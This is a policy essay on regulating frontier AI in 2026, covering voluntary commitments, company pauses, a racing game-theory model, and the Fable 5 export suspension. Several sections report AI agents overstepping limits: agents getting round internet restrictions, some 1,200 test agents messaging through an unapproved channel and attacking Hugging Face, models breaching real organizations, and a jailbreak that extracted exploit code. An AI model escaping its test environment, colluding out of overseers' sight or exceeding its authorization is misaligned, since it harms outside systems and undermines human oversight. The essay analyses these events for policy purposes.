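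Suppose a set of rules would cost the country $20 billion a year in delayed products and paperwork, and would prevent a disaster costing $3 trillion (both numbers are invented). If the chance of that disaster is 1 percent a year, going without the rules has an expected cost of $30 billion a year, and waiting is a mistake. At 0.5 percent, the expected cost is $15 billion, and waiting is cheaper. Nobody can measure the probability precisely enough to choose between these figures, so the answer depends mostly on how much people already fear a disaster.

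Waiting is more attractive if the government learns something in the meantime. It could learn a good deal from incident reports and published tests, which cost companies much less than a license would. If it asks for nothing, it has to rely on what companies volunteer and on their good behavior while it decides.

### What became of the 2023 promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, to share information about those dangers, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

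For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

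The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September.

A company that kept a promise without disclosing it got no credit, so a low score doesn't prove that the company broke its word. This matters most for the worst result, on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit only the 17 percent figure.) Companies have a good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, since thieves could use the details. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three security questions.

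Some of the other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling pictures and sound made with AI, many because they had no models that made either. The promises were also vague. The companies had agreed, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide what would count.

The individual answers are more informative than the average. All 16 companies published descriptions of what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. The companies were most open where they had the least to lose. But nobody knows what they would have done without the promises, so the study can't show how much the promises changed their behavior.

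Some safety reports came late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March as its most capable model, without the safety report that critics said it had promised. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published a report on 16 April that did not mention outside testing, then added twelve days later that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. After British lawmakers complained in August, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI was among the testers.

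Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. That is a defensible reading of the July 2023 promises, which covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. But a company that writes or interprets its own promise can usually find a reading that suits it.

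The reports may also leave out the agents that developers build on top of language models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four had their own safety report. Many developers document the model but publish little about the agent, although the tools, memory and planning they add affect how it behaves.

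A legal duty does not guarantee publication either. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that a third of the training-data summaries it looked for had not appeared by August 2026, a year after the duty to publish them began. But the EU's enforcement powers took effect that month, so the AI Office could write to the companies that had not published and threaten them with fines, a power the White House did not have over Google in 2025.

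Anthropic weakened a more important promise in February 2026. Its safety policy had said it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change was at least candid, and it is better for a company to withdraw a promise openly than to break it under pressure. But Anthropic could withdraw the promise without anyone's permission, and a competitor that had slowed down because it trusted the promise would have had no remedy.

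### The companies that did stop

Leading AI companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. It said it had also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using its riskier training environments. In September, after one of its agents got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

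At the end of that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. This is the best example so far of a company regulating itself, because OpenAI gave up a product before any customer had used it. Meta also said it had delayed a model over safety concerns, and Anthropic postponed a training run at the end of November.

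Most of the earlier pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused its training in August because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The company also decides when a pause ends. In September OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outside body had to agree.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before many employees have access, rather than afterwards. It also recommends that the company take away its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Leaders with that power can still resist pressure to take a risk, but they will feel that pressure most when a competitor is about to release something better.

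### Why each company might race

A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down by itself. Suppose two companies, A and B, lead the field. The invented numbers below show how well each does, counting both its profits and the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
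| A races | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 8 by slowing down too but 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 4 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei's September essay, in which he asked the industry to "pace the frontier", makes sense if the real situation resembles the one in this table. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking on its own was embedded evaluators. His other steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, depend on what others do.

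David Sacks answered that the leaders could just go ahead, which can be read as a claim that the table is wrong. He argued that a company that races risks enormous lawsuits if its product enables a cyberattack. In the post that Townhall printed, he also argued that a company loses customers if its models act erratically or exceed their instructions. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it profitable to give up some power for reliability.

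Those lawsuits and lost customers lower a company's payoff from racing by some amount *c*. If B slows down, A gets 10 − *c* by racing and 8 by slowing down, so it prefers to slow down if *c* is more than 2. If B races, A gets 4 − *c* by racing and 1 by slowing down, so it prefers to slow down only if *c* is more than 3.

If *c* is above 3, Sacks is right and neither company needs anyone's permission to slow down. If it is below 2, both race unless someone makes them stop. If it is between 2 and 3, each will slow down if it can be sure the other is doing so, but will race if it can't. A law may not be necessary then, because it could be enough for outsiders to check what both companies are doing and report it. This is a better argument for embedded evaluators than Sacks allowed.

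Sacks advised the two leaders to agree between themselves not to build superintelligence. But the prisoner's dilemma makes such an agreement difficult, because each company gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. The agreement could also violate American antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Sacks wrote on X that the two leaders should stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption, but their lawyers would want a firmer assurance than his post before the companies signed anything.

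An agreement is also easier to keep because the companies face the same choice repeatedly. In the original table, a company that breaks an agreement gains 2 in the first round. If the other company then races in every later round, the first loses 4 each time, since it gets 4 instead of 8. Unless it cares very little about the future, it should keep the agreement. This reasoning fails if cheating goes unnoticed for long enough, or if the company thinks a few months' lead would decide the contest, for example because its models could then build their successors too fast for anyone to catch up.

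If a third company catches up while A and B wait, the 8 in the table shrinks, and once it falls below 4 the two leaders prefer to race even if they trust each other completely. Sacks thought the leading companies had room to wait, because they had claimed that their lead was growing. He conceded that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement and that this "has to be taken into account as well." Anthropic's condition about a significant lead follows the same logic, because a company may feel that it can't stop for a while unless it is far ahead.

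The size of *c* is still unclear after the events of 2026. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a leading company will sometimes stop on its own, as Sacks said it could. But that delay was for at least six weeks, and OpenAI's pause in August lasted two weeks. A company may accept a short delay that does it little harm but refuse to wait a year while a competitor carries on.

### Agents that got into other people's systems

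Several times in 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic entered computer systems unrelated to their task. In the best-known case, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

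METR investigated and published its findings in August. The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

A license might have helped if it had covered development and required a sealed test environment with somebody watching it. A yearly audit could have checked whether OpenAI had these arrangements, but the auditor would have been there during the attack only by chance. Continuous monitoring had a much better chance of stopping the attack, since there were 70,000 messages to find.

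A reporting law helps later victims more than the current one. A duty to report the attack on Hugging Face would have come too late to help it, because a company can only report what it knows, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. Once OpenAI knew, it told the public within a day, faster than New York's 72-hour limit would require. thezvi argues that any reasonable person would accept that such an attack has to be reported, although it fell far short of California's definition of a catastrophe.

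The earlier incidents are a better test of that idea. The attack on RubyGems, which researchers traced to OpenAI's agents, came in May, two months before the one on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. If the companies had noticed and reported the first of these breaches by May, regulators could have asked every developer to check its test environments before July.

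An audit would probably have helped most with Anthropic's breaches. An outside engineer can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without judging how dangerous the model is. That check is more like measuring the soot from a chimney in Gujarat than deciding whether a safety plan is adequate.

OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The Associated Press linked the company's September pause to those incidents, while the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had triggered the pause on 20 September by reaching an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run itself and disclosed the incident within about five days, so an audit or a reporting duty would have added little. Under a reporting duty, the probing of government websites could have come to light weeks earlier, if OpenAI had noticed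 it by then.

These agents were in tests or in training when they got out, so a law that applies only from release would have covered none of the incidents. Courts can act, but only after an incident. According to thezvi, eight states that are suing OpenAI want a judge to forbid any further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. OpenAI's pause has so far been voluntary, and a ruling for the states would make it compulsory.

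### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government showed that it could take a model off the market without any AI statute. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small number of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

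At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

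Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, giving the government's version, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic, however, called the flaws minor and said it had received only verbal evidence.

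*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested eight other models, including one of its own small ones, and that all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had good reason to want this result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and the government has not published evidence that contradicts the tests.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in the order itself, where he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Hoefer mentions another report, from a single source, that officials worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised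 this with it.

### A power meant for exports

Lutnick used export control law, which lets his department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license to export a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never to control who could use an AI model.

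Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law stretches this far. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

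The department could reply that foreign developers can send a model millions of questions and train their own model on the answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Rozenshtein thought the department had at least a plausible legal basis. An export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive, because the law lets officials stop a possible export first and argue about the technical details later. A company that used the models sued on 23 June, but the suspension ended a week later.

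On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A licensing statute would normally answer these questions in advance.

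On 26 June Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although the filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

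In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Yet for 18 days, one American company, Anthropic, needed a license for one model, under conditions that nobody had published. When Lutnick announced the end of the dispute, he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026).

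On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI was complying with a request, so this was formally voluntary, but two weeks earlier the company had seen the same government take a competitor's best product off the market. Altman wrote that this approach was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

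### Would a statute have done better?

The government's choice of tool for the suspension directly caused problems. Lutnick wanted to keep the models away from foreign military users, but the order also took them away from American hospitals, programmers and security teams. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Because the government published no standard, nobody could rule out that it had singled out Anthropic for political reasons. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order.

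A law like the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model itself, without treating each answer as an export. He would have had to defend the order at a hearing, and Anthropic could have appealed. But customers might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner, because a provisional order under that bill could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the actual suspension.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have had to convince a judge that Fable 5 posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. Based on the public evidence, the government would probably have failed, and the model would have stayed available. That would have been the right result if Anthropic's tests were accurate, but if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said, the requirement could have left the model online during the legal dispute.

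A statute also can't supply technical knowledge that nobody has. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and has proposed four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Hoefer notes that the government already tests frontier models through CAISI but has never published a rule for which findings lead to which restrictions.

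Without such a rule, officials worried about a model can either do nothing or improvise. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules. The Fable 5 case is therefore good evidence for writing down a procedure and a standard of proof in advance. It is much weaker evidence for requiring a license before every release, because CAISI had helped test the model's safeguards and the dispute began only after the public was using the model.
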